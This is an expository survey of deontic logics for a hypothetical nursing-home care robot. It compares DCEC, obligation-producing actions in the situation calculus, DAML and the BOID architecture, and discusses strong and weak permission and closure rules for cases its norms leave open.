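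DCEC\* does have one rule of this sort. R15 says that if φ ↔ ψ, then O(a, t, φ, χ) and O(a, t, ψ, χ) are equivalent, so equivalent conditions are interchangeable. The rule is harmless if φ ↔ ψ must be provable without premises, but as printed it doesn't require this. On a day when the robot misses the dose and nothing is burning, "the robot gave the medicine" and "the building is on fire" are both false and therefore equivalent. The norm against false reports would then imply that if the building is on fire, the robot must not report a missed dose. The 2024 version leaves R15 out.

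### Meaning without possible worlds

In a possible-worlds logic, the robot knows φ if φ is true in every world consistent with its information. DCEC instead uses proof-theoretic semantics, in which the rules for proving and using an operator define its meaning. For example, anyone who can infer "p and q" from p and q, and infer either part from the whole, knows what "and" means without a truth table. Similarly, the meaning of the knowledge operator K comes from its rules. These include inferring that the robot knows φ from its perceiving φ, and inferring that φ is true from the robot's knowing it.

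In *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) consider possible worlds an unrealistic account of thinking, though they accept them for necessity and possibility. They also argue that knowledge requires a justification, which is hard to model with possible worlds. Bringsjord goes further and says he proved in 1985 that such structures are mathematically impossible, but few logicians agree.

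The argument from realism is weak as it stands. The usual complaint about possible worlds is that they make an agent know every consequence of what it knows, and DCEC's closure rule has the same effect. The argument from justification is better, because a robot that acts on proofs can show why it believed something. But K(a, t, φ) has no place for a justification, so the reason appears only in the proof. The event calculus also does not require giving up possible worlds. Patkos's doctoral thesis adds knowledge to the event calculus in a way that aims to keep the full expressive power of possible worlds with less computation.

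Because DCEC rejects models, it also lacks the usual way to show that something does not follow from a norm base, which is to find a counter-model. The 2019 slides begin to address this problem for a small fragment that has propositional logic and belief but no obligations, times or quantifiers. They represent an agent as a set of sentences together with a further structure for each agent it has beliefs about. If the robot's set contains "the door is shut" and its structure for Ann contains "the door is open", then "Ann believes the door is open" is true in the robot's structure. The slides prove that one rule, resolution, preserves truth in such structures. The structures serve much the same purpose as models, although truth in them ultimately means provability.

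### Consistency, soundness and completeness

Without models, soundness and completeness are properties of the theorem prover, which is sound if every proof it produces follows the rules and complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. Bringsjord and colleagues said both were beyond the scope of their 2024 paper and referred readers to a 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues. The 2019 paper gives an algorithm for a fragment of DCEC and lists the proofs of soundness and completeness as future work.

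Consistency depends on which version an engineer uses. One rule should turn "φ1 and φ2 together imply φ" into "φ1 implies that φ2 implies φ". In Bello and colleagues' version and the 2017 version, the resulting formula ends in ψ instead of φ. Since ψ can be any formula, the rule makes everything provable. This is surely a misprint, and the 2024 version corrects it, but a robot programmed with the older rule could prove any action obligatory.

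The corrected rules are consistent by themselves, as long as first-order logic with the event calculus is. One can show this by deleting every operator for perception, knowledge, belief, common knowledge and intention, so that "a knows that φ" becomes φ, and treating all formulas with O, S or D as false. Each rule of DCEC then turns into a valid rule of ordinary logic, so the rules cannot produce a contradiction without premises. They may still produce one when a robot's norms and facts about its situation, such as a jammed dispenser, are added as premises.

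No program can decide in every case whether a formula follows in DCEC. The same is true of first-order logic, although there a systematic search will find any proof that exists. Bringsjord and colleagues also use second- and third-order logic, which allow statements about all properties, and they point out that this guarantee is then lost. They stop the search after a set time. If the robot runs out of time while looking for a proof that it may not enter Ann's room, it has not shown that it may enter.

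## Other ways to combine obligation, knowledge and action

DCEC can express most of what the care robot needs, but a proof search in it may never end. Three other designs combine obligation with action or belief in simpler ways. One makes obligations a result of what the robot does, one calculates them from the value of outcomes, and one treats them as rules that compete with the robot's desires and plans.

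### Actions that create obligations

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963, identifies a situation with the sequence of actions that led to it. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation after action a in s. Fluents take a situation as an argument, so locked(c, s) means that the drug cabinet c is locked in s. Each fluent has one axiom that defines exactly when it is true after an action. The cabinet is locked after an action if and only if the action locks it, or it was already locked and the action does not unlock it. The robot can use such an axiom to prove that the cabinet is not locked, whereas with the event calculus axioms in DCEC it can only prove that a fluent holds.

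Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, treat obligation in the same way. They add a fluent O(s′, s), which here is a relation between situations and not the operator "it ought to be that". It means that s′ is deontically accessible from s, so that everything obligatory in s is true in s′. Their definition of obligation is:

Oblg(φ, s) =def ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

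Here φ[s′] is φ with s′ filled in as the situation. This is SDL's definition with situations in place of worlds, but because O(s′, s) is a fluent, actions can change which situations are accessible.

Suppose the robot unlocks the drug cabinet, and this creates an obligation to have it locked. Before the action, two situations are accessible from S₀: L, where the cabinet is locked, and U, where it is open. So neither having the cabinet locked nor having it open is obligatory.

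1. The robot unlocks the cabinet. Call the new situation s₁. The cabinet is open in s₁.
2. The situations accessible from s₁ are those that result from L or U by any action that leaves the cabinet locked. They include do(lock, U) and do(move, L), but not do(unlock, L) or do(move, U).
3. The cabinet is locked in all of them, so Oblg(locked(c), s₁) is true.

If the robot then crosses the room, each accessible situation s* is replaced by do(move, s*). The cabinet is still locked in all of them, so the obligation persists. Kalala and colleagues state a theorem that obligations begin with the relevant actions, persist while unfulfilled and end when fulfilled. In their example, an agent unlocks a door at time 30. Locking it at 40 ends one obligation but creates another, to notify a manager, which ends when the agent does so at 50.

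The rule for ending an obligation is faulty, however. After an action that fulfils the obligation, it keeps only those results of the action in which the fluent is false. But locking the cabinet leaves it locked in every result, so no situation remains accessible, and by the definition of Oblg everything is then obligatory. The published proof assumes that at least one situation remains. The axiom that combines the rules is also faulty, because ordinary actions trivially satisfy its clause for obligation-producing actions. Read literally, it does not guarantee that the duty to lock the cabinet persists after the robot crosses the room. Both faults look repairable. For instance, the rule for ending a fulfilled obligation could readmit the results of any action that keeps the robot's other obligations satisfied, so that the cabinet is locked in some accessible situations and open in others.

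The most useful part of the design for a robot is regression, Raymond Reiter's method for turning a question about a later situation into one about S₀. Suppose the robot has unlocked the cabinet and moved away, and must work out whether the cabinet ought to be locked. Moving does not lock the cabinet, so the question becomes whether the obligation held before the move. Unlocking creates the obligation, so the question becomes whether some action would leave the cabinet locked in the situations accessible from S₀. Locking it would, so the answer is yes. The robot needs only a description of S₀ and a list of its actions since then.

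Oblg has no argument for an agent, a condition or a deadline. A robot that leaves the cabinet open all night still has its obligation in the morning, but no formula marks the night as a violation. Since Oblg works like SDL's operator, it also allows Ross's inference, from "the cabinet ought to be locked" to "the cabinet ought to be locked or destroyed". The design leaves out knowledge too, although it borrows its method from a 1993 treatment of knowledge by Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque. In their treatment, a robot that looks at the cabinet learns whether it is locked.

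### Obligations from expected value

Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), which Cignarale introduced, starts from what an agent can't rule out. A model has a set of worlds, a relation for each agent that links the worlds it cannot tell apart, and a function f that gives each world a number for how desirable it is. The expected deontic value of an action α for agent i is the average of f over the worlds that i considers possible after α:

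E_i(α) = (f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)) / n

The obligation operator O_i(α | φ) is then true if two things hold:

- i can perform α, and φ is true afterwards.
- E_i(α) ≥ E_i(β) for every other action β that i can choose at that point.

Cignarale applies this to the Miners' Puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, but if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner dies.

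| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. This seems right, but a short argument leads to the opposite conclusion. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

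The argument fails in DAML because obligations depend on information. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, the three values become 10, 0 and 9, and the rescuers ought to block A. Until then, they have no such obligation, even if the miners are in A. Under Horty's rule, obligations depend on the actual situation, so the rescuers would be obliged to block a shaft they cannot identify.

The φ in O_i(α | φ) does not change the average, even though Cignarale reads the formula as "agent i ought to perform α under the assumption that φ". "The rescuers ought to block A, given that the miners are in A" is therefore false, because blocking A is still worth only 5. To express the informed obligation, an engineer has to use DAML's other operator, which describes what is true after an action, and write that after somebody tells the rescuers where the miners are, they ought to block A.

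The calculation also treats all worlds as equally likely. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A is worth 10p, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.9. Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work, though an engineer could imitate a 95% chance by including nineteen copies of one world for each copy of the other.

A hospital example shows how one agent's knowledge could give it a duty towards another. Alice is choosing between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works but is useless for anyone allergic to it, and the second works 40% of the time for everybody. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so she values the drugs at 50 and 40 and ought to give the first. Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If she tells Alice, the values become 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the second. The care robot would be in Bethany's position if it had heard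 Ann mention an allergy to the drug the nurse had chosen.

The expected values don't imply that Bethany ought to speak up, even though this seems obvious. When she chooses, she considers it possible that Alice gives the useless drug and possible that Alice gives the other one, and the average value of these outcomes is 20 whether or not Bethany speaks. The logic can't be used to predict that Alice will act on what she hears. Bethany is obliged to speak only because the published formula includes Alice's knowledge of the allergy in φ, and silence can't bring about that knowledge. With a trivial φ, Bethany ought to speak and also ought to stay silent, because DAML makes every action that ties for best obligatory.

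Cignarale gives axioms for DAML and a proof that they are sound and complete. The proof rewrites each formula containing O_i as one without it, in a logic already known to be complete. But one axiom, as printed, wrongly equates O_i(α | ¬φ) with "i can perform α, and O_i(α | φ) is false". If φ is a contradiction, O_i(α | φ) is always false, so the axiom makes every action that i can perform obligatory, including blocking shaft A. Adding the requirement that α is a best action corrects the axiom, but the published proof uses the faulty version. The error doesn't affect the definition of O_i, which gives the answer to the Miners' Puzzle.

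DAML's actions also change only what agents know. Blocking a shaft keeps the worlds in which the numbers saved fit a blocked shaft, out of those the engineer has already listed, without changing any facts in the model. A care robot would need a list of every outcome of every action in advance, whereas the situation calculus and the event calculus can work out these outcomes from the effects of single actions.

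### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

A robot may have reasons to break a norm. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent designed around such conflicts. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a set of rules of the form "if a, then w", and the agent's type is the order in which these sets take precedence.

The program starts with the agent's observations. A rule is applicable if its condition is in the set of conclusions so far and the negation of its conclusion is not. At each step, the program applies the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds its conclusion to the set. When no rule adds anything new, the program passes the finished set, called an extension, to a planner.

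Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. In six of them beliefs come first, which makes the agent realistic. An agent that puts desires before beliefs suffers from wishful thinking. For example, it wants a long holiday, has reason to believe it can't get time off, and still concludes that it will have the holiday. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) calls a realistic agent social if its obligations override its desires, selfish if its desires override its obligations, and stable if its earlier intentions override both its desires and its obligations.

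Suppose the care robot ought to give Ann her medicine at nine, has a desire rule for staying at its charger, and formed an intention at half past eight to skip her dose. If it also ought to report any missed dose, the six realistic orders give these results:

| Order of precedence | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B, O, I, D or B, O, D, I | Social | Gives the medicine |
| B, I, O, D | Social and stable | Skips the dose and reports it |
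| B, I, D, O | Selfish and stable | Skips the dose and reports it |
| B, D, I, O or B, D, O, I | Selfish | Skips the dose and reports it |

So a social robot can still neglect Ann if it is also stable. Broersen and colleagues accept this for agents in general because intentions are meant to keep behaviour steady, but they would let the agent reconsider. For a care robot, it is the same defect as in Carmo and Jones's logic, where an agent could escape an obligation by deciding to violate it. Obligations should rank directly below beliefs, at least for norms that protect residents.

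The design handles Chisholm's puzzle well, in much the same way as input/output logic with its consistency constraint. Once the robot observes that Ann has missed the dose, the rule about giving it no longer applies and the rule about reporting does. But the extension then does not record the broken duty. It also mixes observations with goals, so the planner needs labels that mark the missed dose as a fact and the report as a task.

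Some conflicts have consequences that appear only later. Suppose the robot must give medicine in two rooms at nine, and must call the nurse for whichever resident it leaves out. If it compares only the two original duties, it will overlook the call. Broersen and colleagues therefore let rules have equal priority, build a separate extension for each way of resolving the conflict, and choose between the complete results. They list several ways to choose, including at random, and say that all have drawbacks.

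They wrote a prototype in Prolog. The 2005 paper linked the four components to the proof rules of input/output logic. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revised the architecture to use abduction, which is reasoning from something to what would explain it. Waldner and colleagues used a related ordering for their simulated robot arm.

### How they compare with DCEC

| | DCEC | Obligation-producing actions | DAML | BOID |
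|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive power | Quantifiers, times, nested beliefs and intentions; duties to act | Quantifiers, times and effects of actions; obligations about states of affairs; no belief | Nested knowledge; duties to choose an action; no quantifiers | Propositional rules for four attitudes; no nesting |
| Meta-theory | Corrected rules are consistent; no published soundness or completeness proof for the full prover | Correctness and regression theorems, resting on a faulty axiom | Soundness and completeness theorems, resting on a faulty axiom | A defined procedure, with links to input/output logic |
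| Uncertainty | Beliefs, with strengths in the inductive version | None | Average over equally likely worlds | Rules that contrary conclusions can block |
| Violated duties | Conditional duties can cover them, but R13 and R14 can produce a contradiction | Left to future work | Recalculates the best remaining action | Drops the broken duty and applies the next rule |
| Software | Theorem prover and planner | None yet; an interpreter is planned | None in the paper | Prolog prototypes |

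DCEC is far ahead of the other three designs in software. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) describes Java and Common Lisp versions of ShadowProver and a planner called Spectra that accepts any DCEC formula as a goal. With Spectra, an engineer could give the care robot the goal that the nurse believes Ann missed her dose. None of the others can currently plan for that goal. DCEC's language can also express more than a norm base needs. For example, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) uses DCEC to model statements about what would have happened.

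For choices like the miners' or the two robots' lift, DAML's averaging is closer to what a robot needs than DCEC's strengths of belief, because a strength measures how well supported a belief is, not how serious the consequences would be if it were false. BOID handles a missed dose best, and an engineer can quickly see which attitude takes precedence.

BOID's ordering could decide which intention survives when R14 makes the robot intend both to enter Ann's room and to stay out, but it would be hard to add to DCEC. BOID applies a rule only after checking that the contrary conclusion is absent. A program can always complete that check with propositional formulas, but sometimes cannot in DCEC. This problem remains even though *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) presents DCEC as one of a family of calculi that are easy to extend, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built ShadowProver to accept new inference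 rules.

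## Weak and strong permission

Logicians call an act weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. This common definition of permission relies on an absence, like BOID's test for applying a rule. An act is strongly permitted if the norm base explicitly permits it or if the permission follows from explicit permissions. The care robot's norm base neither forbids opening the window nor grants permission for it, so opening it is only weakly permitted.

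Von Wright at first accepted that permission is only the absence of a prohibition. He rejected this view in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, because nobody can list every possible act in advance. New skills and institutions create new kinds of act, and whoever issues the norms may never have thought about them. For example, a software update might enable the robot to open windows before the nursing home has decided whether it may. Von Wright concluded that a weak permission, which is the mere absence of a prohibition, is not a norm. A strong permission is a norm, and roughly speaking it exists when the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. The authority may also permit an act without realising it, because a permission can follow logically from its other norms.

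The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin added a distinction between norms and statements about norms. When Ann tells the robot that it may come in, she gives it permission, and her words are neither true nor false. When the nurse reads the care plan and tells a visitor that the robot may go in, she reports a norm and could be mistaken. Alchourrón and Bulygin treat strong and weak permission as two things such a report can mean, as Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, explains:

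- p is strongly permitted in a system if a norm permitting p is among the system's consequences.
- p is weakly permitted in a system if no norm prohibiting p is among its consequences.

They later thought that "positive" and "negative" would have been better names, because "strong" suggests that a strong permission always implies a weak one. That implication fails under their definitions, since a system with conflicting norms can both permit and prohibit the same act, but it holds under von Wright's, since he counts an act as strongly permitted only if it is not forbidden.

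### Three tests for one word

An engineer who wants the robot to check whether p is permitted could program any of three tests:

- Γ ⊬ O ¬p: the robot cannot prove that p is forbidden.
- Γ ⊢ ¬O ¬p: the robot can prove that p is not forbidden.
- Γ contains or implies an explicit norm that permits p.

The first is weak permission, the second is the P p of SDL, and the third is strong permission. To see how they differ, suppose that at ten o'clock, when no medicine is due, Ann consents to the robot entering her room. Let k stand for "Ann has consented" and n for "the robot enters Ann's room". The fourth norm is ¬k → O ¬n. The nursing home might add an explicit permission, k → P n.

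| Act | Γ ⊬ O ¬p | Γ ⊢ ¬O ¬p | Explicit norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the window | Yes | No | No |
| Giving Ann her medicine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entering with consent, original norms | Yes | No | No |
| Entering with consent, added norm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The norms don't determine whether opening the window is forbidden, so the robot can't prove that it isn't. The robot can prove that giving the medicine is not forbidden, because giving it is obligatory and whatever is obligatory in SDL is also permitted, but no norm explicitly permits it. Under the original norms, Ann's "yes" only makes the fourth norm inapplicable. Her consent becomes a permission to enter only with the added norm.

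The tests also behave differently when the norms change. If the manager later forbids robots to enter any bedroom during a flu outbreak, a robot with the original norms loses its weak permission. A robot that also has the permission added earlier can prove both ¬O ¬n and O ¬n whenever a resident consents during an outbreak. This contradiction is a nuisance, but it shows that the manager has withdrawn a permission the nursing home had granted.

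If the norm base is contradictory, as when Ann is asleep behind her door at nine, the first two tests give opposite answers. Every formula is then provable in SDL, so no act is weakly permitted, but the robot can also prove that any given act is not forbidden.

SDL cannot express that the nursing home has never decided about the window, because in SDL everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an extra operator, meaning "according to the normative system", that would let an engineer write that the system does not make something obligatory, optional or forbidden.

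### What a grant adds

Strong permission has several uses that the mere absence of a prohibition doesn't, the most familiar being to make an exception. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a building site with the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". A permission to enter matters there because it overrides a prohibition. Similarly, the nursing home could permit the robot to enter without consent when a resident has fallen.

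A permission can also limit later prohibitions. Alchourrón and Bulygin point out that when a higher authority expressly permits something, a lower authority can't forbid it but can forbid what is only weakly permitted. If the manager has expressly allowed residents to use the garden, a ward nurse has no authority to program the robot to keep them indoors.

A robot can cite a permission as a reason, and other norms can depend on it. In an example from *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019), a shop lets customers exchange clothes that don't fit, and anyone who does so must return the item in its original package. This duty arises only if the program can derive the permission. A nursing home might likewise require the robot to log whose permission it had each time it entered a room.

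Von Wright also distinguished degrees of strong permission. Suppose the nursing home permits Ann to open her own window. If the permission is only a toleration, the home will not stop her, but it does not forbid a robot or a neighbour to stop her. If it also forbids others to hinder her, she has what he called a right. If it orders the robot to help when the catch is too stiff for her, she has a claim. According to *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion*, the legal theorist Juan Ruiz Manero proposed replacing the distinction between strong and weak permission with one between protected and unprotected permission.

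### Permissions for the robot and limits for the manager

In 2003, Makinson and van der Torre extended input/output logic to permission. They used a set G of obligations and a set P of explicit permissions, both written as pairs of a condition and a result. Governatori and colleagues summarise the three kinds of permission that follow:

- (a, x) is a negative permission if G does not yield ¬x when a is true.
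- (a, x) is a static permission if G yields x from a once one explicit permission from P joins it as though it were an obligation.
- (a, x) is a dynamic permission if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to G would forbid something that is already permitted.

Negative permission is weak permission, and the other two are forms of strong permission. Suppose G contains only (¬k, ¬n), so the robot must stay out unless Ann consents. Suppose also that P contains only (k ∧ d, n), where d means it is daytime, so the robot may enter by day if she consents.

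| Condition for entering | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, by day (k ∧ d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent, at night (k ∧ ¬d) | Yes | No | No |
| Consent, whatever the hour (k) | Yes | No | Yes |
| No consent (¬k) | No | No | No |

The third condition separates static from dynamic permission. Consent alone does not trigger the explicit permission, because the robot also needs to know that it is daytime, so (k, n) is not a static permission. It is a dynamic permission, because if the manager forbade entry whenever Ann consents, the ban would also cover the daytime entry that the home has explicitly permitted. The manager can still forbid entry at night.

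A robot needs the static permissions to decide what to do, while the people who write its norms need the dynamic ones to know what they can no longer forbid. A robot that confused the two might enter at night because "consent, whatever the hour" was on its list. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) extends the analysis to the whole family of input/output logics, including one that supports reasoning by cases.

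Now suppose P also contains (e, n), which lets the robot enter in an emergency, and Ann is unconscious on the floor. She has not consented, so G forbids entry while P permits it. The 2003 theory treats the whole code as inconsistent in such a case. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation*, by Stolpe, instead gives the explicit permission priority and removes the obligations that conflict with it, which gives the robot what Stolpe calls an exemption. The nursing home wants this result here, but permissions shouldn't always take priority. If the home permits the robot to vacuum bedrooms but forbids vacuuming while a resident is asleep, the prohibition should take priority.

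### Computing permissions

Defeasible logic lets the engineer decide which norm prevails. Governatori and colleagues write norms as rules that normally hold but can lose to other rules. An obligation rule (⇒O) supports a duty, a permissive rule (⇒P) supports a permission, and a separate list states which rules are stronger than which. The care robot might have two:

- r1: noConsent ⇒O ¬enter
- r2: emergency ⇒P enter

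The program proves that q is obligatory if an obligation rule for q applies and every rule for ¬q either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule for q. In this test, only an obligation rule can defeat a permissive rule. The program proves that q is strongly permitted if a permissive rule for q applies and every obligation rule for ¬q either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule. q is weakly permitted if the program can show that an obligation for ¬q is not derivable.

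With Ann unconscious on the floor, both rules apply. Suppose the engineer has ranked r2 above r1:

1. r1 supports a duty to stay out, but r2 opposes it and no stronger obligation rule defeats r2. So the duty is not derivable, and entering is weakly permitted.
2. r2 supports a permission to enter, and r1, its only opponent, is weaker. So entering is also strongly permitted.

If the engineer forgets to rank the rules, the first step still succeeds, but the second fails because nothing defeats r1. Entering is then only weakly permitted.

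The same thing happens when two obligations conflict. In Governatori and colleagues' example, one rule forbids vehicles from entering a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking of the rules, the program derives neither duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Weak permission can therefore mean either that no norm deals with an act or that the norms about it conflict without a ranking to resolve it. A robot that may do whatever is weakly permitted would be free to enter Ann's room while she sleeps because its norms conflict. An engineer should make the program report which is the case.

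Permissive rules and "defeaters", which block a conclusion without supporting one, can express an exception without creating an obligation. If a sign permits U-turns at a traffic light and the engineer instead encodes it as a duty that overrides the usual ban, drivers who see the sign will have to make a U-turn.

Permissions can also come in order of preference. Governatori and colleagues apply this to US copyright law, which entitles an owner to actual damages or instead to statutory damages, which the court normally sets between $750 and $30,000. The program moves on to the second permission only if it can refute the first. Choosing not to use the first isn't enough, since nobody can violate a permission.

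The program's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the norm base, and Governatori and colleagues proved its algorithm sound and complete. In DCEC, a robot can't always establish a weak permission, because a proof search may never end. The trade-off is that the program uses a much simpler language. Its rules contain only letters, their negations and single deontic operators, so an engineer can't write a permission to do one thing or another.

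### The lift or the stairs

If the nurse tells the robot "you may use the lift or the stairs", she seems to permit each of them. SDL doesn't support this inference. P(p ∨ q) is true if at least one acceptable world contains p or q, and in all of those worlds the robot might use the stairs. Von Wright noticed the mismatch, and logicians call the missing principle free-choice permission:

P(p ∨ q) → (P p ∧ P q)

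It looks harmless, but adding it to SDL makes every permission imply every other, as Governatori and Rotolo show in four steps:

1. ⊢ p → (p ∨ q) (tautology)
2. ⊢ P p → P(p ∨ q) (inheritance, which holds for P as well as O)
3. ⊢ P(p ∨ q) → (P p ∧ P q) (free choice)
4. ⊢ P p → P q (lines 2 and 3)

By this derivation, if the robot may open the window, it may also hand out drugs to visitors. Even a single obligation leads to a contradiction. If the robot is obliged to give the medicine (O m), it is permitted to give it (P m), and by line 4 it is also permitted not to give it (P ¬m). But P ¬m means that the robot is not obliged to give the medicine.

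The argument needs inheritance, so one repair is to give up inheritance for permission, which is more plausible than giving it up for obligation. A norm that lets the robot use the stairs doesn't grant it "the stairs or the laundry chute". But free choice still causes trouble if equivalent formulas are interchangeable. Let n stand for "the robot enters Ann's room" and f for "the robot reads Ann's letters". Then n is equivalent to (n ∧ f) ∨ (n ∧ ¬f), entering and reading the letters or entering and not reading them. Free choice therefore turns permission to enter, P n, into permission to enter and read the letters, P(n ∧ f). Governatori and Rotolo mention a similar inference, in which a patient with stomach trouble who may eat one cookie may also eat several. Some logicians respond by replacing the classical "and" and "or" with connectives that keep track of resources.

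Governatori and Rotolo keep classical logic and restrict free choice instead. They write P_s for strong and P_w for weak permission, and use two rules:

- (P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ O ¬p) → P_s q
- (P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ P_w p ∧ P_w q) → (P_s p ∧ P_s q)

If the fire alarm goes off and the robot must not use the lift, unrestricted free choice would make the lift both permitted and forbidden, but the first rule permits only the stairs. On an ordinary day, the second rule permits both the lift and the stairs. If permission means ¬O ¬p, however, the restriction does nothing, because the second rule's premises already contain its conclusion. So free choice makes sense only for a separate notion of strong permission.

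The restriction does not fully solve the problem of Ann's letters. If entering and reading them is weakly permitted, the second rule makes it strongly permitted. An engineer who treated whatever the norms don't mention as weakly permitted would therefore turn an oversight in the norms into a strong permission. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* also restricts free choice, and notes that even without inheritance, the unrestricted principle can permit a diner not to pay the bill.

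Another approach applies permission to actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a logic in which an action α is permissible, written [α]OK, if every way of carrying it out ends in an acceptable world. A choice between the lift and the stairs is then permissible only if both are, so free choice holds. Permission to use the stairs does not imply permission to use the stairs or the laundry chute, so permitting one action does not permit every other. The encyclopedia calls this strong permissibility, although nobody needs to have granted the permission. The condition is very demanding, since a robot could hardly ever give medicine if every possible outcome had to be acceptable.

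For the nurse's instruction, the simplest fix is to store two permissions, one for the lift and one for the stairs. This fails when using one option rules out the other. Governatori and Rotolo's shop also lets customers keep the clothes and take a refund, but they may not have both the refund and the exchange, so the engineer must add that prohibition separately.

### Is permission anything more than the absence of prohibition?

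Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, denied that strong permission exists as a separate kind of norm. He argued that obligation is the only basic notion, since a system of obligations alone could guide people but a system of permissions alone could not. A permission is informative only when it marks an exception, as when a landlord who is otherwise forbidden to enter a rented house may do so in certain cases.

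Ross also accused von Wright of arguing in a circle. Von Wright imagined a legislator who considers a new kind of act and then commands, prohibits or permits it. According to Ross, this example already assumes that permitting is a third kind of decision. Real legislators keep silent when they see no need to interfere, and Ross had never heard of a law declaring that people may listen to the radio.

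The charge of circularity is fair, but the claim about legislators doesn't apply well to a nursing home. Staff there are asked whether the robot may open a window, and sometimes say yes when no rule forbids it. Ross admitted that a six-year-old can't defend smoking by pointing out that his parents never forbade it. His explanation was that children live under broad, indefinite restrictions, which already prohibit smoking. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* uses the same case to argue against defining permission as the absence of a prohibition, at least where one person gives orders to another.

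Alchourrón and Bulygin made three replies to Ross, and Monti answers each on his behalf:

- **Authority.** They argued that only an express permission stops a lower authority from forbidding an act. Monti replies that such a permission limits the lower authority's power to make norms, and is not itself a norm of conduct.
- **Analysis.** They argued that explaining permission in terms of obligation doesn't abolish it, just as explaining tables in terms of atoms doesn't abolish tables. Monti answers that the dispute is about whether lawyers need the concept, and that they don't if "not forbidden" does all its work.
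- **Repeal.** They argued that one prohibition can't cancel another, so lifting a prohibition must take a different kind of normative act. Monti agrees, but says that the act can simply remove a norm without adding a permissive one.

Monti's answers show that an engineer could do without permissive norms. The emergency exception could go into the fourth norm, which would then forbid entry without consent unless a resident has fallen. A rule about who may edit the norm base could protect the manager's permissions from the ward nurse. But the engineer would have to rewrite the original norm for every new exception, and keep a separate record of who allowed what if other duties depended on that record. Permissive norms are more convenient for a program that has to explain its actions and whose norms keep changing, even if Ross is right that they are not a basic kind of norm.

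On Ross's account, the robot may already open Ann's window unless, like the six-year-old, it is under an unwritten general restriction.

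## What a robot may do when its norms are silent

The care robot will either open Ann's window or leave it shut, although its norms settle nothing about windows. A closure rule determines what the program does in such cases. Let Γ contain the norm base and the known facts. The two simplest closure rules for an action a are:

- **Default-permissive:** the robot may do a unless Γ ⊢ O ¬a, so it is free to act unless it can prove that the action is forbidden.
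- **Default-prohibitive:** the robot may do a only if Γ ⊢ P a, so it needs a proof that the action is permitted.

Here P a means ¬O ¬a, as in SDL, so the default-prohibitive rule also allows any action that is provably obligatory. If Γ is consistent, the default-permissive rule allows everything the default-prohibitive rule allows, plus any action the norms neither permit nor forbid.

Published designs use both rules. Bringsjord and colleagues' 2006 method is default-prohibitive. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 program for judging actions with harmful side effects uses a permissive test, where one condition is that the action "is not forbidden". But the formula printed for that condition has one negation too many. Read literally, it requires that the program cannot prove that the action is *not* forbidden, so a provably forbidden action would pass and a provably permitted one would fail.

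### A legal principle and its critics

Lawyers call the permissive rule, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, the principle of prohibition. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen used it to argue that the law has no gaps. Sucar rejects this argument in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho*, using a definition from Alchourrón and Bulygin. A normative gap exists when the norms distinguish a kind of case but provide no solution for it.

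Suppose the nursing home's norms treat consent and daylight as relevant to entering a room. These two properties give four possible cases, and n properties give 2ⁿ. If the norms forbid entry without consent and permit it with consent by day, no norm covers entry with consent at night. A program could list the four cases and report this gap before anyone switches the robot on.

It would not report the window. Sucar calls a system complete if it has a solution for every case it distinguishes, and closed if it has one for every possible case. The home could complete its norms on entry by filling the gap about night visits, even if nobody there had ever thought about windows.

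The principle of prohibition, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, does not close a system of norms as easily as it seems to, because "permitted" can mean two things. If it means weakly permitted, the principle amounts to "whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden", which is true but doesn't help settle any case. If it means strongly permitted, the principle implies that somebody has granted permission for everything that nobody has banned, which is usually false.

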